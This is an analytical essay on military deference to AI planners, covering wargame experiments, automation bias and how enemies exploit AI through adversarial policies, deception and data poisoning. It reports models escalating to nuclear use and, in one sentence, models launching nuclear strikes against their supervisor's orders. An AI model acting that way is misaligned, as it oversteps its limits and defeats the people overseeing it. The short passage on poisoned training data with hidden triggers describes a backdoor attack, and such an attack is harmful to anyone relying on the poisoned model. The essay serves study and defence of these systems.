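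| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 64% of games |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% of games | 36% of games |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% of games | 29% of games |

*The wins exclude games in which a model played itself.*

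The deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In open-ended games it showed restraint, which its opponents learned to exploit, and it lost every time. In games with a fixed end, it escalated sharply as defeat approached and won three-quarters of the time. An army that had tested it only in open-ended exercises would have badly misjudged it. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects.

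The 95 percent figure depends heavily on the game's design. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. He gave some leaders a taste for risk, counted territory towards victory, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. The figure also cannot be compared with the 8 to 23 percent in the CSIS study, because Payne counts whole games and the CSIS study counts single answers. A player with a 5 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in more than half of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. No people played his game, so it cannot show that the models were more reckless than human leaders would have been.

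*LLMs as Strategic Actors (2026)* comes closer to testing whether AI plans better than people. It gave several models the same briefings and options that people had received in crisis simulations built for training, and compared their choices round by round. But this measures how closely a model's choices match the participants', and a better strategist would sometimes choose differently.

In a 2024 study of a US–China crisis, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness in a campaign planner. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), two of the War College writers who distinguished centaurs from minotaurs, describe a similar result in *AI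 Command and Staff*. In a July 2025 class, they watched Army strategists use GPT-4o to help them respond to an imaginary Chinese cyberattack. The students settled on a far less aggressive policy than the model had first recommended. Neither result proves that the people chose better, since aggression is sometimes the right policy.

This line of research largely began in 2024, when Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented nations. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated at first, although peaceful actions remained more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. Later models therefore still tend to escalate, but the experiments differ too much to show whether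 the tendency has weakened.

### Whether war is too unlike its data

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, then both at the University of Leicester, argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that no amount of data or computing power will make machine learning good at command. They hold that war demands abduction, that machine learning can only do induction, and that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other. *Induction* generalises from past cases. If the neighbour's last nine exercises began at high tide, an inductive planner expects the invasion to begin at high tide too. *Abduction* looks for the best explanation of incomplete and possibly misleading evidence. If the fleet is loading under bright lights with its radios on, an abductive planner might suspect that the neighbour wants the republic to watch it while another force lands elsewhere.

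A shortage of data strengthens their case. Wars are few and differ from one another. Wilcox and Metcalf, who share Hunter and Bowen's view, note that the historian Lawrence Freedman found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. Arquilla makes the same point about nuclear strategy, since only two nuclear bombs have been used in war. Simulations can provide unlimited practice, but a planner will learn the wrong lessons if their assumptions are false.

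War also lacks fixed rules for deciding who has won, unlike chess, where both players accept them. If the republic keeps its capital but loses its southern port and half its army, whether it has won depends on what its government wanted and what losses it was willing to accept.

Wilcox and Metcalf offer the cyberattack exercise as evidence that models cannot reason abductively. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, which ought to have been central, and the facilitator raised it after both the students and GPT-4o had missed it. The exercise therefore does not show that people have an ability the model lacks. In a separate wargame, GPT-4o drafted a plausible plan that ignored resource limits, and the players took half an hour to notice. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is old by the standards of 2026.

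Progress in AI since 2025 makes Hunter and Bowen's absolute version of the argument hard to defend. Their article endorsed the view that general AI existed only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. CSIS notes that by 2026 many technology companies said AI agents did most of their software development under human supervision, work that constantly involves unfamiliar problems. The scenario at Nellis was new to both sides, and its unfamiliarity hurt the people's performance more than the AI's.

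Models also seem to attempt abduction, which means looking for the best explanation of incomplete evidence. The models in Payne's games constantly inferred hidden motives from limited evidence of their opponents' behaviour. In one game, with one turn left before the deadline and victory close, Claude concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking" because GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Claude had picked the wrong explanation, as human leaders often do. It is still unclear whether models can do this reliably enough to run a campaign, but experiments could answer that question.

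Hunter and Bowen consider undecidability an even bigger obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no procedure is guaranteed to solve every case. But human staffs have no such procedure either, and the premise requires only that AI plan better than they do.

The lack of a scoring rule is harder to answer. Developers can train a coding agent on tests that its program either passes or fails. They can check a battle plan's fuel, timing and routes much the same way, and planning software has done well on those. They have no comparable test for whether holding the capital was worth losing the port. A planner trained on a substitute score can also learn the wrong lesson. The model that made the most strategic nuclear threats in Payne's tournament won all of its open-ended games against rivals, so a planner trained to win that game might learn to threaten nuclear attack. A military could gather better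 evidence by having AI plan full exercises against human opponents and asking experienced officers to judge the results. But this evidence would accumulate slowly, because a campaign exercise takes days rather than the seconds needed for a coding test.

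## Whether the advantage requires giving up human judgment

Even if AI writes better campaign plans than human staffs, a military has a reason to stop reviewing the plans only if review makes them worse or takes too long. Both can happen, especially when a commander has only minutes to decide. But most strategic decisions allow more time, and human review can then be worthwhile even if the AI is the better planner. Officers may stop reviewing anyway, because checking a good AI's plans is tedious and overruling it is risky.

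### Prediction and judgment

When something gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. Cheaper bread, for example, increases demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, apply this idea to command, dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. *Prediction* means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as identifying a ship in a blurred photograph or estimating where the ship will land. *Judgment* means deciding how much each outcome matters. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an AI can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

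Machine learning has made predictions easier to produce. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that this makes human judgment more valuable, because somebody has to decide what to do about each new prediction. If software predicts that the fleet will probably land in the south, the island's general still has to choose between risking the southern port and risking the capital. They add that war may not provide the good data or clear judgment that AI needs, so they expect wars fought with AI to involve a lot of uncertainty and controversy.

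They do not think people must make every decision. If officers can specify in advance what to do in each situation, a machine can apply that one judgment thousands of times. Whether this works depends on the data and on how hard the judgment is:

| | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to specify** | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
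| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Lacey's proposal for a commander's intent of tens of thousands of pages would in effect move strategy into the top row by settling every judgment before the war. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that anyone can do this when cases vary too much. They compare the problem to medicine, where some diagnoses determine the treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient.

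Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, reached a similar view by using AI in real campaign planning. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (2026), he describes how his team asked language models to define the headquarters' roles and missions. The headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and conduct diplomacy, often all at once. Every scheme the models produced was coherent, but each failed in a different place, usually because it put one role above the others. The planners finally advised their commander to keep three separate roles and accept the inconsistency. The models had helped, because their drafts took little effort to produce and quickly showed the team where each scheme failed.

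Denzel's wider complaint is that AI produces balanced plans, with evenly weighted objectives and long lists of tasks, while a campaign needs someone to decide which objectives should suffer for the sake of others. He has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as if it were a decision. He thinks someone with authority has to choose what deserves priority, because the answer is not in the data and no algorithm can decide it.

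This combines two claims. The first, that the models tend to balance objectives rather than rank them, rests on one planner's observation of particular models at one headquarters, and it may not hold for later models. The second, about authority, would hold however good the models became, but it doesn't follow that the person in authority has to think the choice through. A government could give an AI's ranking all the authority it needed by announcing that it would follow the ranking.

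### If machines learn to judge

Both arguments assume that machines will stay weak at judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that recent advances had come in machine learning, not from progress towards "automating or surpassing the human mind". In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that AI researchers now anticipated superintelligence, which they defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Unless strategy is one of the exceptions, such a system would also be better at judging whether a port matters more than a capital.

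The economics are less favourable to people than the bread and butter example suggests. According to a research abstract that The Living Library reproduces, prediction and judgment complement each other only "as long as judgment is not too difficult". In complex environments, the value of human judgment depends largely on whether better prediction allows a machine to make the whole decision. It could therefore rise for some years and then fall.

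A machine can also predict people's judgments. After studying the cabinet's past choices, the republic's system might correctly forecast that ministers would give up the port to save the capital. According to a CSIS essay on command, the line between machine prediction and human judgment will blur. But if the cabinet has never considered the question, it has no settled preference to predict, and even if it has, it may change its mind once the port is burning. Asking the ministers takes one meeting, so even a government with a very capable machine can itself decide, with little delay, what a war is for and which risks to accept.

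Human checks on whether a plan will achieve those aims are harder to defend, because they depend on skill, and the AI may be more skilled.

### When review makes plans worse

*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites a 2024 review of earlier studies, which found that people working with AI can outperform people working alone, provided they actively check its output. This finding supports using AI, but it does not show that a military should keep people involved. That would require evidence that the team outperforms AI alone.

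A simple model shows when it would. Suppose the AI's plans are good with probability *g*, and human plans are good 70 percent of the time. The general rejects half of the bad AI plans, but also 10 percent of the good ones, and uses a human plan whenever she rejects the AI's. The share of good plans after review is then

0.9*g* + 0.7 × [0.1*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*)] = 0.35 + 0.62*g*.

This is greater than *g* only while *g* is below about 92 percent. Each bad plan she catches gains her 0.7 of a good plan on average, and each good plan she wrongly rejects loses her 0.3. The numbers are invented, but in general, as the AI improves, she has fewer bad plans to catch and more good ones to reject by mistake. At 97 percent, out of every thousand plans, she would reject 97 good ones to stop 15 bad ones.

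| Good AI plans without review | After review, using human replacements | After review, using new AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| 97% | 95.1% | 98.2% |

The last column changes only what happens after the general rejects a plan. She asks the AI for another instead of using a human plan. If the new plan is as likely to be good as any other, review helps at every value of *g* below 100 percent, because she rejects bad plans more often than good ones. Although she writes none of the plan herself, she isn't deferring, because her judgment can change it. The benefit shrinks if the AI repeats its mistakes. For example, if a plan fails because it relies on a false report about the fleet, the next one will probably fail too unless somebody notices that the report is false.

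Her accuracy matters too. If she rejected only 2 percent of the good plans, review with human replacements would help until *g* reached about 98 percent.

Counting good plans also treats all bad plans as equally bad. Suppose that *g* is 97 percent and that two in every thousand plans, whether human or AI, would lose the capital. The general catches one of the AI's two, but the human plans she uses as replacements add about 0.2 such disasters on average. Her review therefore prevents about 0.8 disasters per thousand plans but adds about 19 ordinary bad plans. It is worthwhile if losing the capital is more than about 25 times as bad as an ordinary bad plan, such as sending a supply convoy by the wrong road.

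The reviewer could do better by screening only for disastrous plans. If she caught half of them while rejecting 1 percent of the good plans, there would be about three more ordinary failures for each disaster prevented. But human plans must also be reasonably safe, because if more than about nine in a thousand were disastrous, her original, broader review would cause more disasters than it prevented.

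People have been both right and wrong to overrule military computers. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false (Keating 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

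A near miss during the war on Iran shows how late people may catch a dangerous error. According to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a report circulating across the US military said a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which cites CNN's four anonymous sources. Keating adds that military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. He calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, but says it isn't publicly known how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. Still, the incident shows that an AI-assisted mistake can spread far through a human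 organisation, and that stopping one can matter far more than a slight drop in average performance.

### Days and minutes

Even a good review takes too long if the enemy acts before it ends. At Nellis, the software saved about 18 minutes on each plan. Those minutes are vital if a missile is on its way, but not if the brigades need a day to load fuel. Staffs can review a plan while forces prepare, so the review delays action only if it takes longer than the preparation. If the republic's reserve needs eight hours to get ready and the staff needs four to examine the plan, the review causes no delay.

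Most strategic decisions have long deadlines. The cabinet can decide weeks before an invasion whether its aim is to hold the capital or to turn the fleet back. The general may have days to decide where to station her brigades, how many missiles to save for the second week, and whether to recommend bombing the mainland ports. Even if she waits until the fleet is at sea to decide whether to send the reserve north or south, the crossing takes five hours.

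Most decisions that must be made within minutes are tactical, such as getting aircraft off a base under attack or hitting a launcher before it drives away. A few are strategic, such as whether to fire back when an attack seems to be under way, and a mistake there could be irreversible. This time pressure is a reason to automate, but it is also a reason to decide on a response in advance or to build forces that can survive a first strike.

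Human intervention is harmful in some tasks. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick when launching from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably than they can. The manual tells them to try to "remain out of the loop" while watching closely. But engineers understand the physics of a launch, the navy has carried out a great many of them, and everyone agrees on what a good one looks like, while none of these conditions holds for a military campaign.

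Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox warn in their Modern War Institute article that slow thinking at the top can also lose a war. They cite Marc Bloch, a historian who served on the staff of the French 1st Army in 1940 and blamed France's defeat partly on its leaders' inelastic minds. The German staffs that outthought them were human too, so Bloch's account is a good reason to want quick and flexible commanders, but it doesn't show that a commander's judgment is itself the handicap.

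### How readily people follow a machine

Review helps only if reviewers use their own judgment. Automation bias would lead them to accept bad plans. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is better than their own opinion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people rely too much or too little on AI advice. Their experiment included 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, among them the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and respondents could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether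 they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether it was thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

People changed their answers after receiving advice 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates include both sensible and mistaken changes, so they measure how readily people followed advice rather than how often it misled them.

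In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. In only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also paid more attention than civilians did to how well tested the adviser was.

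Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of civilians', which would make distrust much more common than excessive trust. But they counted a respondent as rejecting correct advice if she did not change her answer. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, about as many as one would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice. The 44.4 percent therefore almost certainly includes many trials in which the cadet had agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch.

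The difference in automation bias is better evidence, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent correct in practice, while the civilians got 52 percent, little better than chance. The statistical adjustment should correct for some of that gap, but it can't correct for the three years between the surveys, during which AI became far more familiar.

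Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and leave mid-career and senior officers to future research. A general's task also differs, because nobody can check a campaign plan the way a cadet can compare a wing with a picture. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes operations accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. That is many times the cadets' rate, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task. We can't infer from either figure how often a general would approve a bad plan.

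### How advice becomes deference

Workload may be enough to make a military defer to AI without anyone ordering it. On the first day of the war on Iran, a single reviewer working without a break would have had 86 seconds for each of the 1,000 targets, and ten teams dividing the list would have had about 14 minutes per target. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A former senior military official, quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, says the pressure grows during a war because a force works through its prepared target list in about two weeks, and commanders then begin asking how fast the staff can produce more.

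Campaign plans are fewer, but the same thing could happen if AI produced them quickly and easily enough. A staff that spent half an hour on each of forty revised plans a day would need twenty hours. It would have to add reviewers, reject plans unread, approve them unread, or have another program check them. Keating reports that after the strike on the Iranian school, Palantir changed Maven so that it would re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending targets. That may well prevent errors, but it also means that the system that people are supposed to check does more of the checking itself.

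People check a system less carefully when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly very high than with one whose accuracy varied. A general whose system has been right for six months also gets little practice in spotting its failures. She would then be least alert when the system produced a rare disastrous plan, even though the risk of such a plan is her best reason to keep reviewing.

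Organisations can also make trust the default. In 2003 failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automated settings. Israel's Lavender targeting system may be a similar case. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important judgment was the commanders' earlier decision about how much error to tolerate, which more careful analysts could not have fully corrected.

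Losing practice makes it harder to return to human judgment. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop intuition by repeatedly making decisions under uncertainty, so officers who usually defer would have less of it when they needed it. Their reviews of AI plans would also be less useful. If human plans were good only 50 percent of the time instead of 70, substituting them for the AI plans that reviewers reject would stop helping once the AI's plans were good 83 percent of the time, rather than 92. With an AI at 90 percent, a review that used to improve the plans would now make them worse, so the case for deferring would be stronger even though the AI had not improved.

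Fear of blame also encourages commanders to defer to the system. Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If the island's general approves the system's plan and loses the port, she can say she followed the best available advice, but if she overrules it and loses the port, she has to explain why she thought she knew better. Nobody seems to have tested this on generals, and rules that protect a commander's right to refuse could change the incentive. Militaries could also watch for signs that their officers are losing the habit of checking the system's advice, but the former official told Washington Technology that, given the urgency of putting the models into use, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

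## Whether an enemy can exploit a military that defers fully

An enemy who knew that an AI was planning the republic's defence would study the AI and look for an attack it handles badly. The argument for deferring assumes that the AI would still keep its advantage. Evidence from games is mixed. Some programs that beat every ordinary opponent have lost nearly every game to an attacker trained against them, while others have held up against champions who had weeks to look for a weakness.

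### Strength and exploitability

*Exploitability* is how much an opponent who studies a decision-maker can make it lose, however well it performs on average. Suppose an enemy fleet can land on the north or south coast, the two coasts matter equally, and the general must commit her reserve before she knows where the fleet will land. The reserve defeats any landing it meets. Against a clever enemy, her best strategy is to choose a coast at random, which stops half of all landings.

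Suppose an AI planner sends the reserve north 80 percent of the time, and the neighbour's admirals, out of habit, also land in the north 80 percent of the time. The planner stops 68 percent of landings (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so it looks much better than a coin toss, which would stop 50 percent. If the neighbour learns the planner's pattern, it can land in the south every time, and the planner stops only 20 percent. Exploitability is the gap between the enemy's best possible result against the planner and its result against perfect play, here 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points.

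Choosing at random has an exploitability of zero, but it stops only half the landings of an enemy with a strong habit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes the same trade-off in poker, where an unexploitable player wins less from weak opponents than it could.

Results against ordinary opponents can therefore be misleading. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) had a nearly perfect program play a weaker one at a simplified form of poker. The stronger program won an average of 0.72 units a game, but an opponent who knew the weaker program's strategy exactly could have won about 2.4. They add that exploitability is an incomplete measure, because a chess player who loses only to one brilliant line of play scores as badly as one who always resigns. So they also ask how much training an attacker needs to find the weakness, which for a military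 may matter as much as whether a weakness exists.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this attacker learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. The attacker had no access to KataGo's internal workings, but it could feed the copy any position, see how it would respond and use that to plan ahead. It trained first against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

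The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, using 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

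The attacker is bad at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that one of the researchers, a novice, beat it convincingly, although the attacker was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo misjudges how safe such rings are. For most of a losing game, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. If a military planning system had this kind of flaw, its confidence estimates would not warn a general that the plan was failing.

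People can copy the method because it is a simple idea rather than a fixed sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The project's main page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says an amateur can do the same. Finding the weakness, however, took a great deal of computing power. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before, although Go players had been studying KataGo since 2019.

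### How far the defences worked

KataGo's developer added ring positions to the program's training, and the original attacker stopped winning. After more training, the attacker won 47 percent of games against the improved program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own continued practice on ring positions. In the second, an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the weakness. The original attacker rarely or never beat the defended programs, so they trained new attackers.

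| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

*The defended programs examined 65,536 positions before each move.*

Practice and repeated rounds did help, since the unprotected KataGo had lost 82 percent of games even when it examined a million positions a move. Longer thinking also helped. One new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing power, won 81 percent of games when that program examined 512 positions a move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the researchers' institute, reports a smaller drop in another attacker's win rate, from 65 to 27 percent, when KataGo examined 65,536 positions instead of 4,096. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, and a human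 player would have found them no harder to stop than the original.

A network that combines both types may be safer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a network cut the attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 percent. The test used 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, so it doesn't show how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

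Tseng and colleagues found that learning to block any one known attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. The computing power needed to find weaknesses may also be falling. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a fast method that needs no specially trained attacker, and defenders could use it too.

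### What a wartime enemy could do

Someone attacking a Go program can lose thousands of practice games without harm and can see the whole board. The neighbour has neither advantage, but it has several ways to mislead the republic's planner or predict what the planner will do.

**False evidence.** The neighbour can try to deceive the sensors that supply the planner. A planner that received false reports could send the reserve to the wrong coast even if its reasoning were flawless. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is teaching its troops such deception under the name "counter-AI warfare". The troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed junk into an opponent's data and to swamp its computers with noise. According to the Defense One version of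 their article, the PLA's newspaper recommended attacking data, algorithms and computing power at once.

US Army doctrine, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes deception that leaves an enemy confused from deception that leaves it confident and wrong. The second kind requires the deceiver to know what the enemy expects. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, people are easiest to fool when the deception fits what they already believe. If the planner expects a landing at high tide in the north, the neighbour can show it preparations for one.

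The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* describes planting false or manipulated examples in a model's training data. The model may then misidentify what it sees, or fail when it encounters a particular trigger. A hidden trigger is hard to find because the model can still pass ordinary tests. But an enemy would need access to the data long before the war, and could not be sure that the corruption would survive retraining.

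The closest equivalent to the Go attack is for the neighbour to rehearse against a copy of the planner. It might steal the planner, or obtain the commercial model on which the republic built it, and test thousands of imaginary landings to see which ones the planner misjudges. If the copy is imperfect, people may still find weaknesses that work against the real planner, but an automated attacker may not. The attacking Go program won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of its games against two rival programs it had never trained against, whereas human players adapted the ring attack to several programs and won.

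An enemy without a copy of the AI planner can still learn about it from its past moves. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker program that learns from a session's history whether its opponent is, for example, too aggressive or too cautious. *StratFormer* (2026) describes another that plays safely while it learns to model its opponents and only then learns to exploit them.

A poker program can learn from many hands, but the neighbour might see only a few exercises and the first weeks of a war. It could learn faster by provoking the planner, but if it sends ships towards the coast to see how the reserve responds, it may lose them. Acting on what it learned would also make the neighbour predictable. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), agents that exploit one opponent's flaws can be vulnerable to exploitation themselves. If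 the republic guessed that the neighbour would now always land in the south, it could keep the reserve there and stop every landing. The republic might even have faked the preference for the north to draw the fleet south.

### Shared blind spots

A rival whose AI resembles the republic's may be able to develop attacks by testing them on its own AI. The ring attack worked against KataGo, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and two Chinese programs, Tencent's FineArt and Beijing Shenke's Golaxy, even though different teams had built them. It also worked on a different type of network, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that evaluates positions differently, so its training may never expose its errors.

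Military AI planners could share flaws for similar reasons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the American system Defense Llama and the PLA's ChatBIT among AI tools for military command. Both are reportedly based on Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Their common origin gives each side an easy place to start looking for the other's weaknesses, but it doesn't prove that the systems share any, since each side's further training could remove some flaws and add others.

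Similar systems also make a flaw harder to notice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that common AI designs reduce the variety of thinking people need to recognise deception and surprise, a problem they call "algorithmic monoculture". If the republic tested its planner in wargames against a copy, it might miss the flaw because neither side would try the landing that both misjudged. An ally's planner from the same family might also approve the faulty plan.

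### Whether human commanders would do better

People are easy to deceive too. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies' Operation Fortitude South persuaded German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, the operation exploited the Germans' existing biases to keep their reserves away from the beaches. Research for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concludes that humans are the most vulnerable element of military AI, because enemies can manipulate them and they lose skills as they delegate more.

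The Allies could not test their deception on a duplicate German high command before using it, but an enemy with a copy of an AI planner could test a deception on it a thousand times. Officers also differ at least somewhat, so a trick that fools one corps commander may not fool her neighbour. If copies of the same model direct both corps, they have the same flaws, and the trick may fool both at once.

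This is an argument for combining people and machines rather than trusting people alone. The ring attack beats KataGo but not a novice, and an enemy facing both an AI planner and an independent human staff would have to find a plan that fooled both.

### Randomness, retraining and time

Machines can also be hard to exploit. Stratego is a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that varies its arrangements and moves at random, favouring the better ones. In a test, it played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time between games to plan, and received extra money for each win or draw. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen.

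Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran a longer test in an online strategy game where players cannot see most of the map. Their program stayed unchanged for two months and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. The player the game's community regards as its best ever still won 67 of 256 games against it. In Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, the program in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) became harder to exploit as it trained. Attackers won about 1 unit a round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones.

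These are the best results for supporters of deference, and they show that a determined human cannot always find a flaw. But Niemeijer had only 20 games and no copy of the program to train an attacker against. KataGo also withstood years of human scrutiny before an automated attacker found the ring. The Stratego and Generals.io results are therefore better evidence about human opponents than about a rival with a copy of the program and plenty of computing power.

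Randomness also solves only part of the problem. It hides which coast the reserve will defend, but choosing at random among plans won't help if they all rely on a hopeless position that the planner has rated as safe. Randomising well also requires accurate estimates of how much each outcome matters. Sokota and colleagues say their approach suits problems for which developers can build fast, accurate simulators, and nobody has such a simulator for a war.

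Retraining works well against an attack the defender has already seen. A Go program can lose a game, be retrained and play again, but the republic might lose its capital in the first attack. The neighbour has a similar problem, because its attack may work only once and it would have to stake an invasion on a weakness found in a simulation. A neighbour that had prepared would do better in a short war, because a long one would give the republic time to repair its planner.

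The republic can make that preparation harder by keeping its planner secret, changing it often and training it on data that the neighbour lacks. Tseng and colleagues had unlimited access to the programs they attacked, which a wartime enemy should not expect. A real planner would probably be much harder to exploit than KataGo. But a planner can fail in more ways in war than in Go, which has fixed rules and no false reports.

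### Studying the planner instead of copying it

Suppose deference raised the republic's chance of stopping an invasion from 50 to 70 percent if the neighbour had found no weakness, but cut it to 10 percent if the neighbour had found one. Deference would hurt the republic if the chance that the neighbour had found a weakness were more than one in three. The republic would have trouble estimating that chance, because a good record in exercises wouldn't reveal the weakness and the neighbour would keep it secret.

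The neighbour might not need to match the republic's AI. The Go attackers took far less computing power to train than the programs they beat, and never learned to play Go well. If the republic's planner had a similar weakness, the neighbour could gain more from finding one landing that the planner misjudges than from building an equally good planner. It might even welcome further automation on the island, because fewer people there could spot the trick.

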